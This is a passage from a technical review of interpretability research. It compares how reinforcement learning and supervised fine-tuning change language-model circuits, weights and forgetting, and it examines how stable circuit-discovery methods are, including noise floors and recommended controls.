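$$W'=W+U\Sigma\left(\sum_{i=1}^{u}v_iP_i\right)V^\top$$

$U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ contain the $r$ strongest directions of $W$ from its SVD, with $r=2$ in the main experiments. The matrices $P_i$ are random and fixed. Training changes only the numbers $v_i$, and several weight matrices share each set of these numbers. The model has 196 such weight matrices, so 13 trained numbers can adjust all of them if about 15 matrices share each number.

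Reinforcement learning that trained only 13 numbers (26 bytes) raised accuracy on GSM8K from 76% to 91%. SFT with the same 13 numbers reached only 83%. Morris and colleagues attribute the gap to the information each method has to absorb. An SFT example contains many details of wording that don't matter for the answer, and the model has no way to tell which ones to ignore. A reward carries at most one bit per answer, but all of that information is about whether the answer succeeded.

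A new method of solving word problems seems unlikely to fit in 208 bits. The 208 bits more likely select or strengthen something that the frozen weights already do. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the required knowledge before training and that only its style had to change, for instance towards longer answers.

Part of the 15-point gain may reflect the test conditions. In a second set of experiments, which used harder training problems, the same starting model scored 88.2% on GSM8K, and training 13 numbers raised its score to 91.8%. Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, training 13 numbers achieved about two-thirds of the gain from full training, and training 196 achieved 87%. In a Qwen2.5 model specialised in mathematics, however, training 196 numbers achieved only 29%. Llama models also needed about ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen models to reach the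 same performance. Some models therefore need to learn little, but ordinary reinforcement learning could still change them in other ways.

The method confines every update to the two strongest directions of a matrix, and accuracy still improves. The work of Zhu and colleagues suggests that ordinary reinforcement learning tends to avoid such directions, but it can evidently improve a model by changing them.

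### Few weights, many activations

Training 13 numbers can change far more than 13 weights. Through the formula above, a single number can adjust every entry of a query matrix with 3,584 rows and 3,584 columns, or about 12.8 million weights, as well as every entry of the other matrices that share it.

Changing a small share of the weights directly can also have broad effects. Each output of a weight matrix is a weighted sum of all its inputs:

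$$y_i=\sum_j W_{ij}x_j$$

If a matrix has 4,096 inputs and 1% of its weights change at random, each output depends on about 41 changed weights. The chance that a particular output depends on none is $0.99^{4096}$, or about $10^{-18}$, so practically every output changes.

The effect of changing even one weight can spread, because the residual stream and attention carry the altered output to later layers and tokens. If this changes a word the model generates, all the text after it may change too. Most of these effects will be tiny, so the number of affected activations does not show how many of the changes matter.

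A count of changed weights cannot show whether the effect on behaviour is diffuse. Small changes in every layer could feed into one head that controls the answer, and a change to one early head could change the output of hundreds of later heads. To test the conclusion about RL-Zero more directly, researchers could add its weight changes to the base model a few heads or layers at a time and measure pass@1 after each addition. Accuracy should rise gradually in any order if the effect is diffuse, but if one small group of components produces most of the gain on its own, the effect is local.

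## Which circuits survive reinforcement learning and fine-tuning

Training a model on a new task can damage abilities it already had, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Reinforcement learning usually causes less of it than SFT, as you might expect if it changes the model only slightly. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) looked for the reason in the model's circuits and report that reinforcement learning kept more of the starting model's circuit than SFT did.

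### RL's Razor

The study builds on a theory by Shenfeld and colleagues, who trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use. They tested it on six unrelated benchmarks, which cover common sense, factual knowledge, instruction following and code. They trained dozens of models with different settings to compare SFT and GRPO at the same accuracy on the new task. As accuracy on the new task rose, scores on the unrelated benchmarks hardly changed with GRPO but fell with SFT.

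Shenfeld and colleagues argue that forgetting depends on how far the model's outputs have moved on the new task. They measure this with the KL divergence, the average log-ratio between the probabilities that the starting model $\pi_0$ and the trained model $\pi$ give to an answer:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)=\sum_y\pi_0(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}$$

Averaging this divergence over prompts $x$ from the new task requires no data from the old ones.

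In a small image classifier that the researchers could train hundreds of times, this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. Measures of weight or activation change explained only 34% to 58%. In the language models, the divergence explained 71%.

The theory, called RL's Razor, is that reinforcement learning favours solutions with a low divergence from the starting model because it trains on the model's own answers (on-policy data). Suppose the starting model gives one correct answer a probability of 0.3, another correct answer 0.1, and wrong answers 0.6. The nearest distribution with only correct answers keeps the same 3:1 ratio, at 0.75 and 0.25. Its divergence from the starting model is $\log(1/0.4)\approx0.92$ nats. If the SFT examples all use the second answer, SFT pushes the model towards a distribution 2.30 nats away.

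Shenfeld and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning reaches the nearest solution, but under conditions that neural networks do not generally meet. Like the example, the proof uses the reverse divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$. The reverse divergence explained 93% of the forgetting in the image classifier, so the mismatch may not matter much.

Their experiments support the view that on-policy data reduces forgetting. On the chemistry questions, training only on the model's own correct answers caused about as little forgetting as GRPO. On the image task, SFT on labels chosen to minimise the divergence caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, also credit on-policy data. In their experiments with Llama and Qwen models, SFT caused much less forgetting when the model generated new training answers at the start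 of each epoch (one pass through the training data).

Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot explain what a larger divergence does inside the model to disrupt old abilities. The circuit study is an attempt to explain this.

### Finding the circuits

Rojas Nunez and colleagues used the same starting model, science dataset and six benchmarks. For reinforcement learning, they used Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, with 64 answers per question, a reward of 0 or 1 and no penalty on the divergence.

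They selected heads with a learned mask, a technique that Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, had used to select features. Each example pairs two chemistry prompts that differ in the answer key, the molecule or the type of task. While the model reads the first prompt, the mask mixes each head's normal output $a_h$ with its output $a'_h$ on the second:

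$$\tilde a_h=(1-m_h)\,a_h+m_h\,a'_h$$

The researchers then adjust the mask values $m_h$, which lie between 0 and 1, to minimise

$$-\log P(y_{\text{target}}\mid x,\tilde a)+\lambda\sum_h m_h$$

Here $y_{\text{target}}$ is the answer that the swap should produce. The first term favors swapping heads that carry the relevant information, and the second penalizes each swap by $\lambda$. The procedure gradually pushes the values towards 0 or 1, and the heads with values near 1 form the circuit. Because it adjusts all heads together, it can find redundant pairs like the two heads in the toy model.

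Rojas Nunez and colleagues ran this separately on the starting model, the SFT model and the reinforcement learning model. They define differential circuit vulnerability by comparing the mask values of the two trained models:

$$\mathcal C_{\text{vuln}}=\{h:\ m_h^{\text{SFT}}<m_h^{\text{RL}}-\delta\}$$

A head is vulnerable if its value is lower after SFT than after reinforcement learning by more than a margin $\delta$. This definition does not include the starting model, so a head with a value of 0 before training, 0 after SFT and 1 after reinforcement learning counts as vulnerable to SFT, although SFT did not lower its value. A head that both methods remove does not count. The study gives neither the value of $\delta$ nor the number of vulnerable heads, and its main results use the overlap between circuits.

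### How much of the circuit remained

The last row of the table shows the overlap you would expect if each trained model's circuit were a random set of heads of the same size.

| | Starting model | SFT | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads in the circuit | 297 | about 265 | about 296 |
| Share of all 576 heads | 51.6% | 46.0% | 51.4% |
| Starting circuit kept after epoch 1 | – | 63.5% | 69.8% |
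| Starting circuit kept after epoch 2 | – | 59.0% | 72.5% |
| Starting circuit kept, separate overall comparison | – | 52% | 68% |
| Overlap expected by chance | – | 46% | 51% |

The study does not explain why the overall figures are lower than those for epoch 2. Both sets favour reinforcement learning, by 16 and 13.5 percentage points.

These circuits contain half of the model's heads, compared with 18% for the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small and 17% for the AIME circuit that Park and colleagues found in their starting model. Each is a list of heads with no connections between them and every MLP still active, so it is closer to a rough map of where chemistry information passes through the attention layers than to an explanation of how the model answers a question.

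Circuit size also inflates the overlap. In the overall comparison, the SFT model kept about 154 of the 297 original heads, compared with about 137 expected by chance. The reinforcement learning model kept about 202, compared with about 153 expected by chance. Reinforcement learning still preserves more of the original heads after accounting for chance, but about 5 of the 16 percentage points between the methods come from its larger circuit.

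The selected heads are enough to reproduce the behaviour, with faithfulness scores of 1.02 for the starting model, 1.04 after SFT and 1.12 after reinforcement learning. The scores do not establish that these heads are the right ones, because random halves of the model might also score well and the study does not test them.

Rojas Nunez and colleagues describe SFT as a "compressor" that concentrates the new skill in fewer heads. But the penalty $\lambda$ could also make the mask shrink, even if just as many heads took part. If SFT made the model more responsive to each swap, fewer swaps would be enough to produce the target answer.

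They also suggest that reinforcement learning can restore parts of a circuit, since the share it kept rose between epochs. The rise amounts to about eight heads. Over the same period, the circuit's measured causal effect on the answer fell from 15.8 to 10.6 on their scale, so the returning heads did not make the circuit as a whole more influential. (After SFT, the effect fell from 10.4 to 6.3.)

The study's claims about learning and forgetting are harder to check. It reports that SFT learned the new task faster, but it gives no learning curves and no scores on the six benchmarks. It groups models by accuracy on the science questions: below 50%, from 50% to 65%, and above 65%. SFT and reinforcement learning preserved similar shares of the circuit in the lowest group, and the gap between them reached 15.8 points at the highest scores.

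All the circuits come from chemistry questions, but the forgetting concerns other abilities. A model could replace much of its old chemistry circuit because it found a better way to answer chemistry questions, without losing any of its ability to write code. To connect circuit loss with forgetting, researchers would need to extract circuits for those other abilities too.

### More divergence, less forgetting

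Rojas Nunez and colleagues report that their reinforcement learning model diverged more from the starting model, measured by KL divergence, than the SFT model did, yet kept more of its old abilities and more of the circuit. They conclude that output divergence may not reliably predict what happens inside a model. They define the divergence on the old tasks, while Shenfeld and colleagues computed it on the new task in RL's Razor, so the two results are not directly comparable, though they seem to contradict each other.

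A model can diverge a lot on old tasks without performing worse on them. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that the loss on an old task cannot exceed a limit that grows with the square root of the divergence on that task, but the actual loss can be far below this limit. Suppose training shifts a model's probabilities for two equally good wordings from 60:40 to 99:1. The divergence is about 1.2 nats, but accuracy stays the same. If training instead swaps the probabilities of a correct answer (0.55) and a wrong one (0.45), the divergence is only 0.02 nats, yet the model's first choice is now wrong.

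The order of training could also explain the result. Rojas Nunez and colleagues write that they trained the reinforcement learning model from the SFT model, but they also describe both methods as starting with the full original circuit. If reinforcement learning came second, its model would have inherited the changes from SFT and added its own, so a larger divergence would be unsurprising. Reinforcement learning would also have restored heads that SFT had removed, rather than preserved them. Shenfeld and colleagues trained both kinds of model directly from the starting model.

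Other evidence suggests that divergence on the new task is a useful but imperfect guide to forgetting. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52 between the two. When they trained a small Llama model on arithmetic puzzles with GRPO, the divergence was 70.6 and scores on old tasks rose slightly. SFT on instruction following produced a smaller divergence, 61.1, but lowered those scores by 26.2 points. However, divergences from different tasks may not be directly comparable. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation on one dataset and often a negative one on another, but each comparison included only six models.

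*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why a model could change a lot on a new task without forgetting. It treats the model's outputs as a mixture of an old part and a new part. If the two barely overlap, reinforcement learning can shift the new part with almost no effect on the old one. In a similar simulation by Chen and colleagues, however, reinforcement learning did cause forgetting when the new target was far from where the model started.

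The circuit result therefore does not refute RL's Razor. The result comes from one model and one task, and Rojas Nunez and colleagues do not report repeating the training or the circuit extraction. Shenfeld and colleagues have trained dozens of versions of the same model on the same data. Extracting circuits from those versions would show whether circuit overlap predicts forgetting better than divergence does.

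### Which weights change

In *Scalpel vs. Hammer*, Rajani, Gema and colleagues (2025) compared how GRPO and SFT change a model's weights. They trained OLMo-2-7B-Instruct with each method on the same school-level mathematics questions, using solutions from DeepSeek-R1 for SFT. The table shows accuracy in percent. MMLU tests general knowledge and IFEval tests instruction following.

| Model | MATH-500 | GSM8K | MMLU | IFEval |
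|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 35 | 80 | 62 | 68 |
| GRPO | 40 | 78 | 59 | 47 |
| SFT, 1 epoch | 32 | 73 | 57 | 22 |
| SFT, 3 epochs | 42 | 56 | 58 | 33 |

GRPO degraded the model less than SFT did, but it still lowered the model's IFEval score by 21 points. Part of that drop may come from the fixed answer format the model learned under both methods, which can conflict with a user's formatting instructions.

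Both methods changed the query and key matrices most, especially in the middle layers, and the value and output matrices less. Rajani and colleagues suggest that GRPO may lead heads to attend to different tokens but pass on the same kind of information. A head that changed this way could still count as kept in the circuit study.

SFT also changed the MLPs in the middle layers more, and its changes were larger everywhere. On a normalised scale, they ranged from about 0.04 to 0.07, compared with 0.001 to 0.0014 for GRPO. SFT's changes were roughly 40 to 50 times larger, but its learning rate was also 50 times higher, which could account for nearly all of the difference. The researchers call this an important confound. When they tried higher learning rates for GRPO, training became unstable.

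Like the circuit study, they found that SFT alters a model more than reinforcement learning does. This also fits Park and colleagues' finding that more heads emerged after SFT. Their results differ on divergence, which was higher for SFT on MATH-500. RL's Razor predicts this, since MATH-500 is close to the training task. But the weight measurements combine all the heads in a layer, so they cannot show whether particular heads survived.

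Large weight changes were also a poor guide to what caused the forgetting. Rajani and colleagues suspected that changes to the middle MLPs had damaged factual knowledge, so they repeated SFT with those MLPs frozen. Freezing them did not improve MMLU accuracy, which was 57%, compared with 58% without freezing. Training only the query and key matrices did not improve the MATH-500 score and reduced the IFEval score to 26%.

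Controlling which attention heads train may work better. In *Ranking and Partitioning of Attention Heads for Sparse and Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a separate set of heads for each successive reinforcement learning task. They report that this reduced forgetting while the model still learned the new task. They also found that broadly the same heads have the largest gradients across tasks, so ordinary training on a second task may disturb heads that the first one depends on.

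This is more direct evidence that forgetting depends partly on which heads change, but it does not show which heads were responsible in the science experiment. Researchers could test the roughly 140 heads that dropped out of that experiment's circuit after SFT by restoring their original outputs. If losing those heads caused the forgetting, scores on the old benchmarks should recover more than they would after restoring the same number of other heads.

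## Does the same analysis find the same circuit twice?

Rojas Nunez and colleagues report that 68% of the starting model's circuit remained after reinforcement learning. To judge that figure, we need to know how much of the circuit would have reappeared if they had extracted it again from the starting model with different prompts. When other researchers have repeated the analysis without changing the model, the second circuit has often differed a great deal from the first.

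### Two correct circuits in one network

One possible reason is that a network can contain several correct circuits, as the toy model with two interchangeable heads does. In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if unlimited data would narrow it down to a single value. By analogy, a circuit is identifiable if only one subgraph meets the criteria for explaining the behaviour.

An invented example is a network that computes exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs $x$ and $y$ is 1. Its four hidden units form two routes to the output. Route 1 subtracts "$x$ and $y$" from "$x$ or $y$", and route 2 adds "$x$ but not $y$" to "$y$ but not $x$". The output is 1 if the two routes add up to at least 1.

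| $x$ | $y$ | Route 1 | Route 2 | Output of the whole network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 |

Either route alone gives the right output on all four possible inputs, and both use two hidden units, so neither accuracy nor circuit size is a reason to prefer one. Yet they share no hidden units and correspond to different algorithms. If a researcher extracts route 1 before training and route 2 afterwards, training will seem to have replaced one algorithm with another, even if no weight changed.

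In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for multiple explanations of the same behaviour in trained networks small enough to check every subgraph. A network with two hidden layers of three neurons, trained on XOR, contained 85 circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. On average, each circuit allowed about 536 different ways of assigning logic gates to its neurons. In further experiments, widening the hidden layers from two to five neurons raised the median number of explanations per network from 38 to 910,000.

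These counts may exaggerate the disagreement. A perfect circuit did not have to be minimal, so adding a harmless neuron to one could produce another. Language models are also very different from such tiny networks. Méloux and colleagues say an explanation may not need to be unique if people only want to predict or control a network. But uniqueness matters more when researchers compare circuits across training, because they treat a difference between two circuits as a difference between two models.

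### Repeating EAP-IG with other prompts

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much circuits vary in language models. They applied EAP-IG, the method Park and colleagues used, to GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. The tasks were indirect object identification (IOI), subject–verb agreement, and completing a date with a later year than the one in the prompt (greater-than). They compared the edges of two circuits $A$ and $B$ with the Jaccard index:

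$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

The index is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with nothing in common. Between these extremes, it is lower than the percentage of shared edges. If two circuits of 100 edges share 70, the index is $70/130\approx0.54$.

The prompts were varied in three ways. The first, bootstrap resampling, drew prompts at random from the original dataset, so that some appeared several times and others not at all, and was repeated 100 times. The second generated new datasets, and the third paraphrased the prompts. The table gives the average Jaccard index between circuits from the same model.

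| Model | Task | Bootstrap | Fresh datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | IOI | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| | Agreement | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Greater-than | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| | IOI | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| | Agreement | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Greater-than | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| | IOI | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| | Agreement | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |

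The bootstrap results average 0.56, which means that two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their edges. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that a circuit should score at least 0.8 under bootstrap resampling to be called stable, and only one of the eight results reaches that threshold.

The low bootstrap values for IOI in the Llama models are partly due to poor circuits, which disagreed with the full model on about two-thirds of the prompts. Circuits from the fresh datasets disagreed on 15% to 22% and were much more stable. Fresh prompts should produce at least as much variation as resampled ones, so the original and fresh datasets probably differ in some other way, such as size.

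Some of the variation comes from the model itself. When the researchers patched the edges of GPT-2 small one at a time, without gradient approximation, the standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half its mean. With EAP, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. Averaging over more prompts makes the estimate more precise. If the standard deviation equals the mean, the standard error is about 3% of the mean with 1,000 prompts and about 18% with 30. AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so an edge near Park and colleagues' fixed threshold could easily fall above or below it.

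The circuits differ only within a small part of the model. The researchers extracted 330 greater-than circuits from GPT-2 small, using different data and settings. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any of these circuits, and seven edges appeared in more than 80% of them.

### Changing the settings

Changing the settings can alter a circuit more than changing the prompts. Méloux and colleagues compared two EAP-IG circuits for the greater-than task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. For the first, they summed each edge's scores over the prompts and replaced activations with their averages. For the second, they took the median score and replaced activations with their values on corrupted prompts. The first circuit had 28 edges and the second had 10, but they shared only three (a Jaccard index of 0.086). Each circuit disagreed with the full model on about 20% of prompts, so this test gives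 almost no reason to prefer either.

The corrupted input also affects which circuit the analysis finds. When the same researchers corrupted prompts for GPT-2 small by adding random noise to the token vectors, the circuit they found changed with the amount of noise. They also cite earlier work by Fred Zhang and Neel Nanda as evidence that results can depend on the corruption method.

The scoring method can affect which circuit is found more than the task does. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* extracted circuits from five models with EAP-IG and with relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with a different signal passed back through the layers. Circuits from the two methods for the same task had an average Jaccard index of 0.23, compared with 0.56 for EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks.

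The nodes in these circuits were whole attention heads and MLPs, and many of the same MLPs appeared in the circuits for every task. Ablating a task's own EAP-IG circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. A comparison with random heads would not reveal this lack of specificity, because general-purpose components can matter much more than random ones without being specific to the task.

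### Faithfulness depends on the ablation

A faithfulness test may not identify the right circuit, because its result depends on how the researcher removes the rest of the model. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) tested this on the published IOI circuit. Researchers can ablate either the components or the edges outside the circuit. They can also use either mean ablation or resample ablation, which replaces an activation with its value on another prompt.

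Resample ablation gave lower faithfulness than mean ablation, although the difference was statistically significant only for components. Computing the average over more prompts gave higher faithfulness. Some combinations of choices gave scores above 100% or below 0%. If the original researchers had used one of those combinations, they might have chosen different edges and arrived at a different algorithm.

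Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that keeping every outgoing connection of a selected component, rather than only the selected edges, raised their circuits' accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. The component version of the test can therefore be much more lenient. Rojas Nunez and colleagues' faithfulness scores come from this kind of test, because their circuits are lists of heads with all their connections intact.

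Researchers can also run these checks as formal statistical tests. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) test how well a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, how far the behaviour is localised in the circuit, and whether the circuit is minimal. They applied the tests to six circuits from the literature. Synthetic circuits, hard-coded into a model, matched the ideal properties, while circuits discovered in transformers met the criteria to varying degrees. The tests evaluate a single circuit, so they do not measure how much a second extraction would differ from the first.

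### A better score and a remaining problem

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, argue that some of the instability comes from the way EAP-IG computes scores. EAP-IG multiplies the total change in an activation by the average gradient along the path from the corrupted input to the clean one. This ignores the fact that an activation may change quickly at one point on the path and slowly at another. Their alternative, CEAP, multiplies the gradient at each step by the change during that step:

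$$\text{CEAP}=\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}g^k\,(a^{k+1}-a^k)$$

Here $a^k$ is the activation at step $k$ and $g^k$ is the gradient of the metric with respect to it.

Suppose an activation rises from 0 to 0.9 in the first of two steps and from 0.9 to 1 in the second. The metric's slope with respect to the activation is 0 in the first step and 2 in the second, so the metric rises by 0.2 in total. CEAP gives $0\times0.9+2\times0.1=0.2$, whereas EAP-IG gives $1\times(0+2)/2=1$.

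Wu and colleagues used CEAP and EAP-IG to extract circuits from four GPT-2 and Pythia models, on each of four separate sets of 1,000 prompts. The CEAP circuits overlapped with each other about as much as the EAP-IG circuits did, and often more. The two methods' circuits were similarly faithful.

CEAP did not remove the variation caused by different wording, and the researchers think this variation reflects real differences inside the model. They extracted a separate circuit for each subject–verb prompt in GPT-2 small and found two groups of sentence templates. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between groups. Paraphrasing had a smaller effect in the earlier study, perhaps because that study extracted circuits from whole datasets or changed the wording less.

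If different wordings activate different circuits, this is a serious problem for studies like the one by Zhang and colleagues, in which each model processed its own solutions.

Faithfulness can also differ enormously between individual prompts, but Wu and colleagues regard this variation as mostly harmless because it often comes from dividing by a number close to zero. Suppose switching from the corrupted to the clean prompt changes the full model's metric by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.21. The faithfulness score is 21, although the two changes differ by only 0.2.

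### Different edges, same computation

Two circuits with different edges may still carry out the same computation. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this with a copying task, in which a model sees a sequence of unrelated words, then the start of the same sequence again, and has to continue it. They sorted words into four bands by their frequency in the pretraining data and added a control condition with words from all four bands. They extracted three circuits per condition from each of five Pythia models, using new sequences each time. Their method, ACDC, patches edges one at a time and removes those that barely affect the output.

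| Model | Jaccard index, same band | Jaccard index, different bands |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 |

The gap between the columns is statistically reliable in every model, so word frequency affects which edges ACDC selects. But in the 1.4-billion-parameter model, even two circuits from the same frequency band shared only about 56% of their edges, compared with about 54% for circuits from different bands (both figures assume circuits of equal size).

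The edges that appeared in only one band were not specialised for it either. Adding them to the edges found in every condition improved accuracy on the other bands by 81% to 97% of the gain on their own band. Only 1% to 2% of these band-specific edges appeared in all three repeated extractions, compared with 57% to 82% of the edges common to all conditions.

The same tests did detect a difference where one existed. The researchers trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another. In the six models where direct ablation had confirmed that copying and recall used different components, the circuits extracted for each differed in both edges and function.

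The study's results are also a reason to be cautious about EAP-IG. In the larger models, EAP-IG circuits kept only 2% to 15% of the full model's accuracy, while ACDC circuits of the same size kept 79% to 99%. The comparison covered a single task and very sparse circuits, and larger EAP-IG circuits could do better.

### The noise floor

In a training study, the noise floor is the difference between two circuits extracted from the same checkpoint. A difference between two checkpoints is evidence that the circuit changed only if it exceeds this floor.

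In an invented example, a researcher extracts a circuit of 100 heads from a starting model and another of 100 heads from the trained model. The circuits share 68 heads, so the researcher reports 32 emergent heads. The researcher then extracts a second circuit from the starting model, using different problems, and it shares 70 heads with the first. By the same definition, 30 heads are emergent even though no training took place between these two extractions. The training comparison has only two more, and the researcher can't tell which two of the 32 they are. If further extractions from the starting model share anywhere from 64 to 76 heads with the first, even those two could be noise. An overlap of 40 heads between the starting and trained models would be much stronger evidence that training changed the circuit, because it is far below that range.

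For a fair comparison, the circuits from the two checkpoints must also come from different problems. If the repeated extractions use new problems but the two checkpoints share the same ones, the shared problems could raise the overlap across training and hide a real change. The trained model needs repeated extractions too, because its circuits may be more or less stable than those of the starting model.

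With five extractions per checkpoint, a researcher could run a permutation test. There are 126 ways to divide ten circuits into two groups of five. If training had no effect, the true division into "before" and "after" would have a 1 in 126 chance, or about 0.8%, of separating the circuits more clearly than any other division. Three extractions per checkpoint would allow only ten divisions, so the probability could not fall below 10%.

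The noise floor also affects how to interpret the overlaps that Rojas Nunez and colleagues found, which were 68% after reinforcement learning and 52% after SFT. If two extractions from the starting model shared 70% of their heads, reinforcement learning would have caused almost no detectable change, while SFT would probably have caused a real one. If the two extractions shared 95%, both methods would have changed the circuit substantially.

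For the emergent heads, the closest evidence comes from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which Park and colleagues also trained. The bootstrap indices for its circuits, 0.33 to 0.69, suggest a high noise floor, but those circuits had at most a few dozen edges and came from one-token tasks. Lists of heads are probably more stable than lists of edges, since a head can stay in a circuit when its connections change. Nobody has measured the noise floor for heads in circuits from competition problems.

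A strict cutoff can also make a change in ranking look like the arrival of new heads. Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, ranked heads by their causal effect on a pattern-completion task while varying the number of examples in the prompt. In Qwen3-4B, for two of the circuit's three stages, the top-five lists from different numbers of examples shared only one head, even though the model's weights were the same. The top-ten lists shared four or five. The leading heads had mostly changed rank rather than been replaced by new ones.

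A difference above the noise floor does not by itself establish a new mechanism. The circuits for different frequency bands differed by slightly more than the noise floor, but the extra edges were almost equally useful on every band. A training study therefore also needs to show that the new heads do something the old circuit cannot.

### Controls for a training study

Five controls would address most of these problems:

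- **Repeated extraction** from each checkpoint measures the noise floor.
- **Random heads**, equal in number to the circuit's heads and from the same layers, show how much damage any ablation of that size causes. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* uses a similar control, matched for the number of heads and MLPs.
- **Held-out prompts** show whether a circuit works beyond the examples that selected it. The same study extracts circuits from 1,000 examples and tests them on 200 others.
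- **Several ablation types** show whether a result depends on what replaces a head's output.
- **Several training seeds** separate the effect of the training method from the accidents of one run.

The table lists the earlier studies that trace changes from reinforcement learning to heads or connections, and shows whether each one used these controls. "Unclear" means the researchers may or may not have used the control.

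| Study | Repeated extraction | Random heads | Held-out prompts | Several ablation types | Several training seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | No | No | Partly: some ablation tests used new benchmarks | Partly: mostly zero ablation, with mean ablation in a pilot | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | Partly: three datasets and several solution lengths | Does not apply | Does not apply | Unclear | No, for the public model pairs |
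| *The Thinking Leakage* | Partly: top ten heads measured again on new answers | Yes, when blocking attention | Yes | Unclear | No |
| *Ghost Heads Across Training* | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Rojas Nunez and colleagues | No | No | Unclear | Unclear | No |

The result for L18H19 in *The Thinking Leakage* is the least exposed to the noise-floor objection, because both models read identical text.

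Of the missing controls, repeated extraction would take the least computation because it needs no further training. Park and colleagues extracted roughly 25 circuits over 2,500 steps of GRPO, and extracting 25 from a single checkpoint would take about as much computation as those extractions did.

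## Do heads keep their roles across training, seeds and models?

Researchers can establish that a circuit exists at one checkpoint by extracting it repeatedly, but this doesn't show whether the same heads will have the same role after further training, or whether another model solves the task in the same way. The longest record of how heads' roles change comes from pretraining.

### A steady algorithm with changing heads

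Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed circuits through 300 billion tokens of pretraining. They studied five models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of open models with 154 saved checkpoints each. For each checkpoint, they used EAP-IG to look for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the full model's performance on each of four tasks: indirect object identification (IOI), the greater-than task with years, subject–verb agreement, and choosing "he" or "she" to match a name.

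In the 160-million-parameter model, heads gained and lost roles during training. L4H6 began to copy names after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. In the final IOI circuit it is an induction head, which finds an earlier copy of the current token and promotes the token that followed it. L5H9, the main head for continuing sequences such as days of the week, lost that behaviour late in training, just as L11H0 became better at it. Performance on the tasks stayed roughly level throughout.

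Tigges and colleagues then asked whether the algorithm had changed along with the heads. At the end of training, the models perform IOI in much the same way as GPT-2 small. Induction heads detect the repeated name, along with duplicate-token heads in the larger models, and S-inhibition heads steer the name movers away from it. Copy-suppression heads also lower the repeated name's score.

At each checkpoint, they searched again for heads with these functions. They then ablated each group's connections to the next step and measured the damage as a share of the damage from ablating everything that could feed that step. The name movers and copy-suppression heads accounted for more than 70% of that total, and the other groups generally for more than 50%. In models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, these shares stayed stable when individual heads changed.

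This is good evidence that an algorithm can persist even when the heads that carry it out change, but the remaining 45% of the effect comes from components outside the description. The test also covers only the algorithm found at the end of training, so it could miss another one working alongside it. Competition mathematics is a harder task with more ways to reach the answer, and Tigges and colleagues warn that such tasks may not show the same stability.

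### What happens to heads that leave a circuit

A head that drops out of a circuit may have stopped contributing or moved to another step. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, distinguished these cases for induction heads in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token.

The test sequences consist of random tokens in which a pair AB appears once and A returns at the end, so the right continuation is B. A head counts as an induction head if, at the second A, its attention to B is at least 50 times its average attention to other positions. All three models had such heads within their first 20 billion training tokens. The first and final sets of induction heads had a Jaccard index (the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either) of only 0.29 to 0.33.

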